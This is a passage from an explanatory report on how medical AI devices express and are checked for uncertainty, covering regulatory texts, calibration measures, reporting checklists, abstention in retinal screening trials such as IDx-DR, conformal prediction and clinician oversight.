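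Canada's Medical Devices Regulations are similarly general. Software must perform as its maker intends, and the maker must validate that performance. A device that measures something must stay within tolerance limits suited to its medical purpose. Health Canada's *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025) recommends that makers of AI devices describe the system's performance and limitations, and explain how they will monitor it after sale. The guidance does not bind makers, but Health Canada uses it when reviewing licence applications.

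### The international principles

The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators that includes all three and the European Union, issued its own version in January 2025. The Forum cannot make law, so its principles bind a maker only if a national regulator adopts them or a buyer puts them in a contract.

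Several of the principles concern uncertainty, but none sets a numerical requirement. Developers should keep training and test data independent, use a suitable reference standard, and test the device under clinically relevant conditions. The assessment should focus on the clinician and the AI system as a team. Users should receive clear information, which in the 2021 version includes known limitations and performance in appropriate subgroups. Developers should also monitor models after release and manage the risks of retraining them.

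The three national regulators followed these with a 2024 statement on transparency. It advises makers to consider when users need information as well as what they need, for example by showing a warning at the relevant step of a task. Clinicians would then not have to remember the limitation from the labelling. But a maker could follow both sets of principles closely and still provide no confidence output. The principles would be too vague to enforce as contract terms unless the buyer added the metrics, patient groups and limits that the regulators left open.

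The comparison below includes the American texts. None of the binding ones contains a general requirement for makers to show calibration.

| Jurisdiction and text | Confidence output for each case | Calibration of probabilities | Abstention | Monitoring after sale | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: regulations and special controls | No general requirement | No general requirement | No general requirement | Incident reporting, with further duties for some device types | Yes |
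| United States: FDA draft guidance, January 2025 | Optional, but the maker should explain any it includes | Suggests a calibration plot for continuous risk scores | No general recommendation, though its sample device rejects poor recordings | Suggests a monitoring plan for some devices | No |
| European Union: Medical Device Regulation | Not required | Not mentioned for probabilities; requires accuracy, precision and stability of diagnostic devices | Not required | Requires a surveillance system | Yes |
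| European Union: AI Act | Not required, but users must be able to interpret the output | Not mentioned; the maker must declare accuracy and its metrics | Mentions fail-safe plans as an option | Requires a monitoring plan | Yes, for high-risk devices from 2 August 2028, with exemptions for some existing models |
| Great Britain: device regulations | Not required | Not mentioned for probabilities; requires limits of accuracy for measuring devices | Not required | Requires a surveillance system | Yes |
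| Canada: device regulations | Not required | Not mentioned for probabilities; requires validated software performance | Not required | Incident reporting; separate guidance recommends performance monitoring | Yes, except the guidance |
| International: IMDRF principles | Not mentioned; users should receive clear information | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Recommends monitoring deployed models | No |

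## How do clinical validation standards test whether a probability can be trusted?

The binding rules largely leave calibration to the maker, so the detailed methods for checking it come from statisticians and medical journals. They have published several voluntary checklists for studies of prediction models and AI devices. Using the checklists requires some knowledge of the measurements, so this section explains the measurements first.

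All the measurements need evaluation data from patients whose records the developer did not use to build the model. Each patient has a score from the model and a result from the reference standard.

### Average risk, intercept and slope

The simplest check, calibration in the large, compares the average predicted risk with the share of patients who have the disease. It would detect a model that predicted twice the true risk for every patient, but it can't show whether a model makes the same error for high-risk and low-risk patients.

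For that, an analyst can fit the equation

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b · logit(score)

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The analyst uses logistic regression on the evaluation data to estimate the intercept a and slope b. If the scores are well calibrated, a is close to 0 and b is close to 1, so the equation returns each score almost unchanged.

The intercept moves all the risks in the same direction. If b is 1 and a is −0.69, the true odds are half the predicted odds. A predicted risk of 20% then corresponds to a true risk of about 11%, and a predicted risk of 50% to a true risk of about 33%.

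The slope shows whether the scores are too extreme. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, patients with a score of 2% have a true risk of 12.5%, and patients with a score of 90% have a true risk of 75%. The scores are too extreme at both ends. This often happens when a developer fits a complex model to too few patients and the model picks up chance patterns. A slope above 1 means the scores are too close together.

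A model with an intercept of 0 can still be miscalibrated if its slope differs from 1. In the example with a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, a patient with a score of 10% has a true risk of 25%. Analysts therefore usually estimate the intercept with the slope fixed at 1, which measures calibration in the large, and then estimate the slope separately.

### Calibration curves and expected calibration error

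A model can have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 and still be wrong over part of its range, because errors in different places can cancel out in the fitted line. A calibration curve shows these errors by plotting the observed frequency of disease against the predicted risk. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal, and a model that overestimates risk falls below it. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) describes a graph as the best way to assess calibration and recommends a smoothed curve, which estimates the frequency at each predicted risk from patients with similar predictions.

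The part of the calibration curve near the treatment threshold matters most. If a clinic treats patients with a risk of 10% or more, a score of 8% that should have been 12% changes the decision, while a score of 60% that should have been 70% makes little difference.

Machine-learning researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort patients into groups by score, find the gap between the average score and the observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

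ECE = Σ (n_k/N) · |observed frequency in group k − average score in group k|

Here n_k is the number of patients in group k and N is the total number of patients. The ECE depends heavily on how patients are grouped. Suppose a model gives 500 patients a 10% risk of disease and another 500 a 30% risk, and 100 patients in each set have the disease. The observed frequency is 20% in both sets, so if each set is its own group, the ECE is 10 percentage points. If the analyst puts all 1,000 patients in one group, the average predicted risk and the observed frequency are both 20%, so the ECE is zero.

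Very small groups cause the opposite problem. If every patient has a true risk of 20% and the model predicts 20%, the ECE should be zero. But with one patient per group, each observed frequency is either 0% or 100%, and the ECE comes out at about 32 points. Even with ten groups of 100 patients, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 3 points. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret unless the supplier also states the number of patients and how they were grouped. The ECE also doesn't show whether the model overestimates or underestimates risk.

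### How many patients a curve needs

A calibration curve from a small study can look wrong by chance. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a risk of 10%. Usually between 4 and 16 of them will turn out to have the disease, so the plotted frequency could easily be 5% or 15%. With 1,000 such patients, the usual range narrows to between 8% and 12%.

Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it for a reliable calibration curve. At a prevalence of 10%, that would take about 2,000 patients. The first AEYE-DS trial had only 57 patients with the disease, so it would have been too small even if the device had given probabilities. The FDA's invented Disease X study had 5,000, which is ample.

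A fixed minimum is crude because the number needed also depends on how widely the scores vary and how much precision the decision requires. Researchers can instead simulate studies of different sizes and choose one large enough to give acceptably narrow confidence intervals. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) found this more reliable than rules of thumb.

### Calibration within subgroups

Good calibration across all patients can hide serious errors in some of them. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk of a disease and 200 have it, so the model is perfectly calibrated overall. But in group A, 140 of 800 patients (17.5%) have the disease, and in group B, 60 of 200 (30%) do. A clinic that treats patients with a predicted risk of 25% or more would treat nobody in group B, although the group's actual risk is above that threshold.

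Neither the intercept nor the overall curve would show this. Raising every score would improve the scores for group B but make those for group A worse, so the developer would have to recalibrate the groups separately or find a predictor that explains the difference.

The FDA's draft also warns that acceptable performance in some subgroups can hide worse performance in others. For example, it says a model may learn to use demographic information instead of signs of the disease if patients from different groups attended different hospitals and one group had more disease in the training data. Such errors are hard to find in complex models, because people may not be able to understand the variables these models rely on.

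Checking each subgroup takes many more patients. If a group makes up a fifth of a study and 10% of its members have the disease, the study needs 10,000 patients to include 200 cases from that group. Even the Disease X study would have too few cases in its smallest groups for a reliable curve.

### Net benefit

A well-calibrated model can still be useless. If 10% of patients have a disease, a model that gives everyone a risk of 10% is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whom to treat. Net benefit measures whether using a model leads to better decisions than treating everyone or treating no one. The formula is

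net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) · t/(1 − t)

where TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, N the number of patients and t the risk threshold for treatment. The last term sets the penalty for a false alarm. A doctor who treats at a risk of 10% is willing to treat nine people without the disease in order to treat one who has it. Each false alarm therefore counts one ninth as much as a true positive, and t/(1 − t) = 0.1/0.9 = 1/9.

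In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill, and the threshold for treatment is a 10% risk. A model that produces 80 true positives and 170 false alarms has a net benefit of 80/1,000 − (170/1,000)/9, or about 0.061. Treating everyone would produce 100 true positives and 900 false alarms, so its net benefit is 0.1 − 0.9/9 = 0. Treating no one also has a net benefit of 0. The model's result is equivalent to finding 61 of the 100 ill patients with no false alarms.

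Poor calibration lowers net benefit. Suppose a second model overestimates risk and flags another 200 patients, whose true risk is only 5%. It finds 10 more ill patients, so its sensitivity rises from 80% to 90%. But it raises 190 more false alarms, and its net benefit falls to 0.05. A buyer who compared only sensitivity would choose the second model despite its lower net benefit.

The answer can change with the threshold. If a disease is so dangerous that doctors would treat at a 2% risk, each false positive counts 1/49 as much as a true positive. If the first model gave the same 250 positive results, its net benefit would be about 0.077, compared with about 0.082 for treating everyone, so doctors would do better to treat everyone than to use the model.

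Decision curve analysis repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds and plots the results. The FDA's draft also lists it as a method for continuous risk scores. The results are useful only if the thresholds reflect how doctors and patients weigh a missed case against a false alarm.

### Standards for prediction models

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for researchers publishing studies that develop or evaluate prediction models. An international group wrote it after two rounds of surveys and a consensus meeting, and it replaced a 2015 version. Several of its 27 items concern calibration. Researchers should name every measure and plot they used to evaluate performance, for example of discrimination, calibration or clinical utility. They should report results with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and justify the number of patients. If they recalibrated the model, for everyone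 or for particular groups, they should describe how and report its performance afterwards.

A researcher who calculated only an AUC could comply with the wording of the item on measures by naming it. Collins and colleagues state that the checklist does not prescribe how to evaluate a model and is not a tool for judging quality. But the checklist makes an omission easier to notice, because a reader can see from the list of measures that nobody checked calibration.

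Many of the same researchers wrote *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a separate tool for judging quality. It has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers evaluated it. One of the evaluation questions is whether they assessed performance appropriately, such as by measuring calibration, discrimination and net benefit. Leaving out calibration can therefore count against a study, but a "no" to one question does not automatically mean a high risk of bias. The assessor still has to decide how serious the omission is.

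Both documents also address a common cause of poor calibration. When a disease is rare, developers sometimes add copies of ill patients' records to the training data. If 10% of patients are ill and the developer raises their share of the data to half, the odds of disease in the data become nine times too high, and a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a score of about 50%. The AUC may not reveal this error, because the ranking of patients may be unaffected. Subtracting ln 9, about 2.2, from the logit of each score would correct it. TRIPOD+AI includes an item on reporting any such correction. PROBAST+AI has questions on whether the developer recalibrated the model and whether researchers evaluated it on data with the natural proportion of ill patients.

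Neither document specifies how far a slope may differ from 1 before a model becomes unacceptable. Neither is legally binding, although a journal or funder can require researchers to use them. Moons and colleagues describe the use of prediction models in healthcare as "largely unregulated". They intend the tool for manufacturers, regulators and clinicians considering a purchase, among others. Reviewers have begun to use it. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, for example, applies it to models for women who had diabetes in pregnancy.

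TRIPOD+AI was developed mainly for models that do not generate text or images, and large language models were outside its scope. However, it says that many of its principles should also apply to generative AI.

### Standards for trials and accuracy studies

Three other standards cover studies of AI systems in use or of their diagnostic accuracy. CONSORT-AI is for randomised trials, which compare care with an AI system to care without one. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu et al., 2020) added 14 items to the existing checklist for trials. Researchers should specify the system's output, explain how it contributed to decisions, and describe how they handled poor-quality input. They should also report any analysis of the system's errors or justify not doing one. None of the 14 items mentions calibration.

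That omission is understandable, because researchers don't have to check the probabilities to find out in a trial whether patients fare better. But a good result applies to the hospitals in the trial, and a hospital where the disease is less common would still need to know whether the probabilities were accurate for its own patients.

DECIDE-AI covers the stage before a large trial, when a few clinicians first use a system to make real decisions. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries and published it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022). Researchers following it should describe the system's outputs and how users saw them, give its performance in earlier validation studies, and report how often users agreed with its recommendations and why they departed from them. DECIDE-AI also has no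 item on calibration, although the earlier performance results could include it. The items on users still matter for uncertainty because a well-calibrated probability does little good if clinicians misread it.

STARD-AI is a reporting guideline for studies that compare a diagnostic system's results with a reference standard, as the AEYE-DS trials did. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published it in September 2025 as *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. The project's protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, argued that without such a guideline, readers were poorly placed to judge the quality of studies or compare their results. Diagnostic accuracy studies usually report sensitivity and specificity. Both measures score yes-or-no answers, so a researcher can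 estimate them precisely without testing whether any probability behind those answers is calibrated.

The FDA's draft cites CONSORT-AI, DECIDE-AI and SPIRIT-AI (a related guideline for trial protocols) in a footnote on resources for clinical studies. The draft is advisory, so citing these guidelines does not make them legally binding. The footnote omits TRIPOD+AI, which deals with calibration more directly and was published nine months before the draft.

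### How often studies report calibration

Two of the reviews that Collins and colleagues cite counted how many studies assessed calibration. Collins, de Groot and colleagues (2014) examined 78 articles that tested prediction models on new patients, and found that 67% did not report evaluating calibration. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, and found that 64 reported an AUC but 56 (79%) did not address calibration. The second review suggests that the original TRIPOD checklist, published in 2015, had not solved the problem. Its higher figure does not show that reporting got worse, because the two reviews covered different kinds of study.

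*Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, kept the older version of PROBAST as its main assessment tool, partly to allow comparison with earlier reviews. The reviewers also explained that many of the studies did not report details such as calibration and thresholds, so a full assessment with the new version would mostly have measured poor reporting.

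There is limited evidence on whether the newer standards have helped. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines* covered 65 trials published after CONSORT-AI appeared. The typical trial reported 90% of the recommended information, but only 10 trials stated that they had used CONSORT-AI, and only 3 of the 52 journals endorsed or required it. The high score may therefore be due more to general habits of reporting trials than to the new standard. The score also does not measure calibration, because CONSORT-AI does not cover it.

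The counts from 2014 and 2019 predate TRIPOD+AI, so they cannot show its effect. The 2026 review of risk models in cardiac surgery suggests that calibration remains neglected, but it doesn't compare reporting before and after the new checklist. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) introduced a system for scoring how completely studies follow the checklist, which gives researchers a consistent way to make that comparison. The score measures how fully researchers reported their work, so a model from a high-scoring study could still give wrong probabilities.

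## What happens when the system declines to give a result?

Researchers calculate sensitivity, calibration curves and net benefit from the results a system gives, and they usually leave out patients who get no result. A system can therefore look more accurate by giving results for fewer patients. The maker decides when the system declines, and that decision affects both the published accuracy and the number of patients who get no result.

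### Quality checks and confidence thresholds

A system may decline to give a result because its input is poor. IDx-DR, the retinal device in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, has two algorithms. The first checks the focus, colour balance and exposure of four photographs, and whether they show the right part of the retina. The second looks for disease, but only in photographs that pass. The check takes seconds, so the operator can retake a bad photograph straight away.

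A photograph can be sharp enough to pass a quality check and still leave the diagnosis in doubt. For such cases, a maker can set a confidence threshold and have the system withhold any result below it. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and should also lower the error rate among the answered cases. Suppose a system classifies 1,000 images and is correct on 98% of the 600 it is most confident about, 90% of the next 250 and 60% of the last 150.

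| Images the system answers | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 97 | 9.7% |
| The 850 most confident | 85% | 37 | 4.4% |
| The 600 most confident | 60% | 12 | 2.0% |

Cutting coverage to 60% prevents 85 errors but also withholds 315 correct answers. An error rate of 2% therefore means little unless the maker also states the coverage. The trade-off also depends on how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. If the score were unrelated to correctness, a higher threshold would reduce coverage and leave the error rate at about 9.7%.

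### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a compromise between giving one answer and giving none. The system returns a set of possible answers, which is larger when the model is less certain. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains how to build such sets from a model that gives each possible diagnosis a probability.

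The developer sets aside, say, 500 cases with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. If the sets should include the correct diagnosis 90% of the time, the developer sorts the scores and takes the 451st smallest as the cut-off. (In general, the cut-off is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of cases and α is the acceptable miss rate.) Suppose the cut-off is 0.85. The set for a new patient then includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85, or 15%. If the model gives a skin lesion a 97% probability of being a benign mole, the set has one member. If it gives 55% to melanoma, 35% to a benign mole and 10% to everything else combined, the set is "melanoma or benign mole".

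The method guarantees that

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is the new patient's data, Y the correct diagnosis and C(X) the set. Confusingly, statisticians call this probability coverage too. Conformal coverage is the share of sets that contain the right answer, which can be 90% even if few patients get a single, usable answer.

The guarantee holds however bad the model is, though a bad model produces larger or less useful sets. It requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 500 calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking. Ignoring ties, its chance of being among the lowest 451 is 451/501, or just over 90%. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) notes that exchangeability is a weaker assumption than the usual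 one that cases are independent draws from the same distribution. But it can easily fail at a new hospital with different patients or scanners.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models for chronic kidney disease on patients from a different hospital population. The models' prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time but did so only 22% to 25% of the time. Two of the models still gave nearly every patient a single answer, which was wrong for about three-quarters of them. The study presents this failure as a useful warning that a model is outside its valid domain, but a hospital would see the warning only if it already had the right answers for some of its own patients.

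Even without such a shift, the guarantee holds only on average across all patients. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives the example of a system whose sets include the right answer for 92% of white patients and 62% of black patients. If 95% of patients are white, the system still meets a 90% target. In the paper's own test on seven types of skin lesion, the sets included the right answer more often than promised for benign moles and less often for melanoma. A developer with enough cases from every group can calibrate the system for each one separately.

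The guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, but a hospital has only one. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the guarantee's clinical relevance for that reason. With 50 cases and a 90% target, about one calibration set in 20 would leave the true coverage below 83%. With 500 cases, about one in 20 would leave it below roughly 88%.

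Conformal prediction is least useful for yes-or-no questions, which are common in medicine. A set containing both "disease" and "no disease" gives the doctor no information, so it amounts to abstention. Mehrtens and colleagues show that a 90% guarantee does not usefully limit the error rate when the system gives a single answer. A system could meet the guarantee by giving 80 of 100 patients a correct answer, 10 a wrong answer and 10 both answers, in which case 11% of its single answers would be wrong. It could also meet the guarantee by giving 90 patients both answers and 10 a wrong one, in which case all of its single answers would be wrong.

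To control errors among the cases the system answers, they recommend selective classification, in which the system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. The developer uses test cases to choose a threshold at which the answers meet a target accuracy with high probability. As the threshold rises, fewer test cases remain above it, eventually too few to support a strong guarantee.

### How discarded cases can inflate accuracy

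The FDA's 2025 draft warns that images a quality filter rejects as poor may be good images of difficult cases. In its example, two invented devices, A and B, use a phone camera to detect a skin disease. They have the same diagnostic model, but A has a stricter filter. A may therefore appear more accurate, because its results leave out difficult cases that B's results include.

Suppose a clinic tries both devices on the same 100 patients with the disease. Device A gives no result for 20 and detects the disease in 76 of the other 80, a sensitivity of 95%. Device B gives no result for only 4 and detects it in 86 of the other 96, including all 76 that A found, a sensitivity of about 90%. B finds 10 more patients than A, yet its sensitivity is lower because the calculation leaves out patients who got no result.

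The FDA suggests that the maker examine the share of cases the filter drops, which is 20% for A and 4% for B. It also suggests repeating the analysis with every dropped case counted as a model failure. Sensitivity is then 76% for A and 86% for B, which reverses their ranking.

This worst case assumes that nobody finds the disease in the dropped patients. If all of them saw a specialist who made the right diagnosis, the clinic would find 96 of the 100 cases with A and 90 with B. A would find more cases than B if more than about 63% of the dropped patients saw the specialist, although its stricter filter would probably also send more healthy people there. Which device is better therefore depends partly on how reliably the clinic follows up patients without a result.

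### Patients without a result in the IDx-DR trial

The trial of IDx-DR took place at ten American primary care practices in 2017 and enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The practices' own staff, who had never photographed eyes before, operated the device after four hours of training. As in the AEYE-DS trials, the reference standard was the majority grade of three expert readers, who saw a fuller set of images taken by certified photographers. Partway through, the investigators began recruiting people with high blood sugar to include enough cases of disease.

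The trial's sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7%, both adjusted for this recruitment, come from 819 of the 892 participants who completed it. Of the rest, 40 had no complete reference grade, and 33 had a reference grade but no result from the device, even after retakes and eye drops. Those 33 were 3.9% of everyone with a reference grade, and 10 of the 33 (30%) had the disease. The investigators considered this comparable to the 24% among the other participants. With so few patients, the true proportion could be from about 17% to 47%, so the trial can't rule out that the device abstained more often on people with the disease.

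The investigators' worst-case analysis covered only the 40 participants without a reference grade, and it lowered sensitivity to 80.7%. Applying the FDA's second check to the other 33 lowers sensitivity from an unadjusted 87% to 83% (173 detections among 208 ill participants) and specificity from about 90% to 86%.

The device's warnings are meant to prevent that outcome. According to the FDA's summary, available in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a patient who still has no result after eye drops may have retinopathy that threatens their sight, or another problem such as a cataract. The clinic should always immediately retest or refer a patient without a result. If the practices had referred all 33 participants without a result, they would have referred 183 of the 208 participants with the disease, or 88%, and 23 more people without it.

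### Rejected images in everyday use

The same device abstained far more often in a German diabetes hospital. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) followed 875 inpatients there. Staff could not get a full set of images from 10.5% of them, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%, so only 63.4% received a result. Among patients with a result, the device detected 94.4% of severe retinopathy. Sensitivity and specificity both fell when the researchers included the patients without one.

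Differences in procedure probably explain much of the gap between the German and American results. The German staff did not use eye drops, and the protocol did not let them retake images the software had rejected. In the American trial, 64.7% of participants needed only one set of photographs, close to the German figure, and 23.6% needed eye drops. A clinic can therefore learn little from a trial's abstention rate unless it will follow the same procedure. Training also affects how often the software rejects images. It rejected 46.9% of one medical student's image sets on the first day and none on the fourth, but 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

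An overly strict filter does not seem to have been the main problem in Germany. Only 5.1% of the available images were gradable by ophthalmologists but not by the software. *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* found a similar pattern. IDx-DR gave no grade for 81 of 495 patients whom at least one specialist could grade, but none of those 81 were gradable by all three specialists.

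Google's researchers observed how rejected images affected patients and staff when 11 Thai clinics used a different retinal system. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) reported that clinics with limited resources could not always produce images that met the model's quality thresholds. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's article on the study, *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or who couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed no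 disease.

Most of the burden of abstention therefore falls on patients and clinical staff, not the maker. Patients make another journey, nurses repeat their work, and specialists see people who were referred only because their photograph was poor. The usual calculation of sensitivity leaves those patients out, so the maker's published figure doesn't fall.

Some patients are also much more likely than others to get no result. In the American trial, the investigators could not analyse 29% of participants with a cloudy or ungradable lens, compared with 5% of the rest. They could not analyse 12% of people aged 65 or over, compared with 6% of younger people, or 13% of Black participants, compared with 6% of white participants. These counts include the 40 people without a reference grade, so not every case was due to the device. The investigators reported no significant difference by race, but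 a simple comparison of Black participants with everyone else shows a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

In the German study, patients who received a result had an average age of 46, while those whose images the software rejected averaged 61. Only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm got a result. The device also gave no result for many of the patients who most needed a referral. Of 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, 37% had no full set of images, compared with 10.5% of patients overall. Hunfeld and colleagues examined each factor separately, so age or small pupils may explain part of that gap.

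## Does handing uncertain cases to a clinician work?

Many rules for medical AI assume that a doubtful result becomes safe once a clinician has checked it. US law even exempts some software from device regulation because a clinician can check the reasoning behind its output.

### The exemption for decision support

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information of the kind found in patient records and treatment guidelines. Its recommendations must be for health professionals, not patients. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support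 Software* (2026) gives the agency's non-binding interpretation of these conditions.

Software that analyses images can never qualify for the exemption, so the FDA regulates AEYE-DS and similar devices however easily a doctor could check their results. The independent-review condition matters most for risk calculators and tools that work from patient records. The FDA recommends that makers of such software explain in plain language what information it uses, how it works and how well it performed in validation studies. The agency also recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected data. One of its examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer trained the software on 100,000 cases, but doctors cannot see which parts of the patient's record it used or which variables influenced its advice, so it fails the condition and remains a device.

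The FDA also treats software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, as a device, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the system gave no prompt. The FDA says time pressure makes this bias worse.

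The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options was a device. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This applies, for example, to software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Agency staff said at a public briefing that a prediction over this shorter period fails the independent-review condition (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026, transcript).

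The law firm Covington noted in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has not defined when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate" or settled which decisions are time-critical. The guidance includes AI in a list of methods a maker might describe but gives no advice specific to it, so the firm is nearly right that the guidance does not address AI.

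A clinician's review is a poor test of calibration. NICE Framingham, the British model that overestimated cardiovascular risk, resembles the FDA's example of software it would not regulate. A doctor could find such a model's inputs and method sensible without knowing that a predicted risk of 20% should be 12%. Detecting that error requires outcomes from many patients, and a doctor reviewing one recommendation has only one patient's record. The maker's summary of its validation studies might reveal the problem, but the FDA's guidance does not specifically recommend that the summary include calibration.

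### Evidence on the clinician and the device together

For software still regulated as a medical device, the FDA's 2025 draft guidance recommends testing whether the human check works. The recommended evidence depends on the clinician's role. If the device works largely alone, its own accuracy matters most. If a clinician interprets the output, the FDA may focus on how well the clinician and device perform together. For software that helps doctors interpret scans, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' accuracy with and without the device.

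An average from a reader study can hide what happens when the device is wrong. Suppose doctors working alone interpret 800 of 1,000 scans correctly. The device is right on 900 scans and wrong on 100, and the doctors alone would get 60 of those 100 right. With the device, they get 810 of the 900 right but only 20 of the 100. Their total rises from 800 to 830, so the device improves the average, even though the doctors catch far fewer of its errors. Reporting results separately for the scans the device got right and those it got wrong would show this.

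The FDA also wants evidence that users can find, understand and apply the information a device gives them. Formal user testing is necessary if a device involves a critical task, meaning one that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. Makers of other devices can choose to test usability to show that a screen, label or training course controls a risk. For complex devices, the agency suggests a small clinical study that records how users interpret the outputs and what they do next.

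The FDA acknowledges in the draft that some neural networks are too complex for users to understand fully, even if they know all the inputs and internal weights. Users may therefore be unable to verify a recommendation independently. Because the exemption depends on independent review, it is hard to see how software that uses these networks could qualify unless the FDA accepts a general account of how the model works as a sufficient basis for that review.

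### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems, including most medical AI, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves makers considerable discretion.

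Laux and Ruschemeier (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025) believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that requiring awareness of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated systems, is enough. The Act requires the maker of a system to enable that awareness, but people over-rely on the system in the organisation that uses it, partly because of how that organisation arranges their work. A separate article requires the organisation to assign oversight to competent people, but does not mention the bias.

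Enforcement is also difficult, because proving that someone relied too much on a system may require knowing what the right decision was. This is easier in medicine, where a biopsy or a later diagnosis often establishes the right answer, so a hospital can count how often its doctors followed wrong advice.

Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Policing and border control may be exempt. The Article does not require a second person for medical AI.

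### Three ways to divide the work

In the simplest design, a clinician reviews every case and sees the system's score. This saves little work, and the system can influence every decision. In other designs, the score determines who reads a case or how many people read it. In the most automated design, the system closes high-confidence cases itself and a clinician sees only the rest.

Researchers have tried the most automated design on past mammograms. In a study by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, described in the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging*, software ruled out the scans least likely to show cancer. At one threshold, this reduced radiologists' workload by 17%, but it also ruled out 1% of the scans with cancer. *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* (2019) tested a similar division of work for pneumonia. The model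 made confident diagnoses in more than half of the test cases, and a group of radiologists decided the others. Together, they were more accurate than either alone.

Handing over uncertain cases reduces errors only if clinicians make fewer mistakes on those cases than the system would. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the system made 37 errors on the 850 it was most confident about and would have made 60 on the other 150. If clinicians get 80% of those 150 right, they make 30 errors and the total falls from 97 to 67. If they get 60% right, the total stays at 97 and the hospital has paid for 150 extra readings with no gain in accuracy. A clinician's average accuracy across all images may overstate their accuracy on these 150, because images that are difficult for the software may also be hard for people.

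Learned deferral addresses this problem. A second model estimates who is likelier to be right about each case, and sends case x to the clinician if

P(clinician right | x) > P(AI right | x)

If the AI has a 60% chance of being right about a blurred image and a clinician has a 50% chance, the AI should decide. If the AI has an 85% chance of being right about an unusual lesion and a clinician has a 97% chance, the clinician should decide. A rule that sends cases to a clinician only when the AI's confidence is below 80% would do the opposite in both cases.

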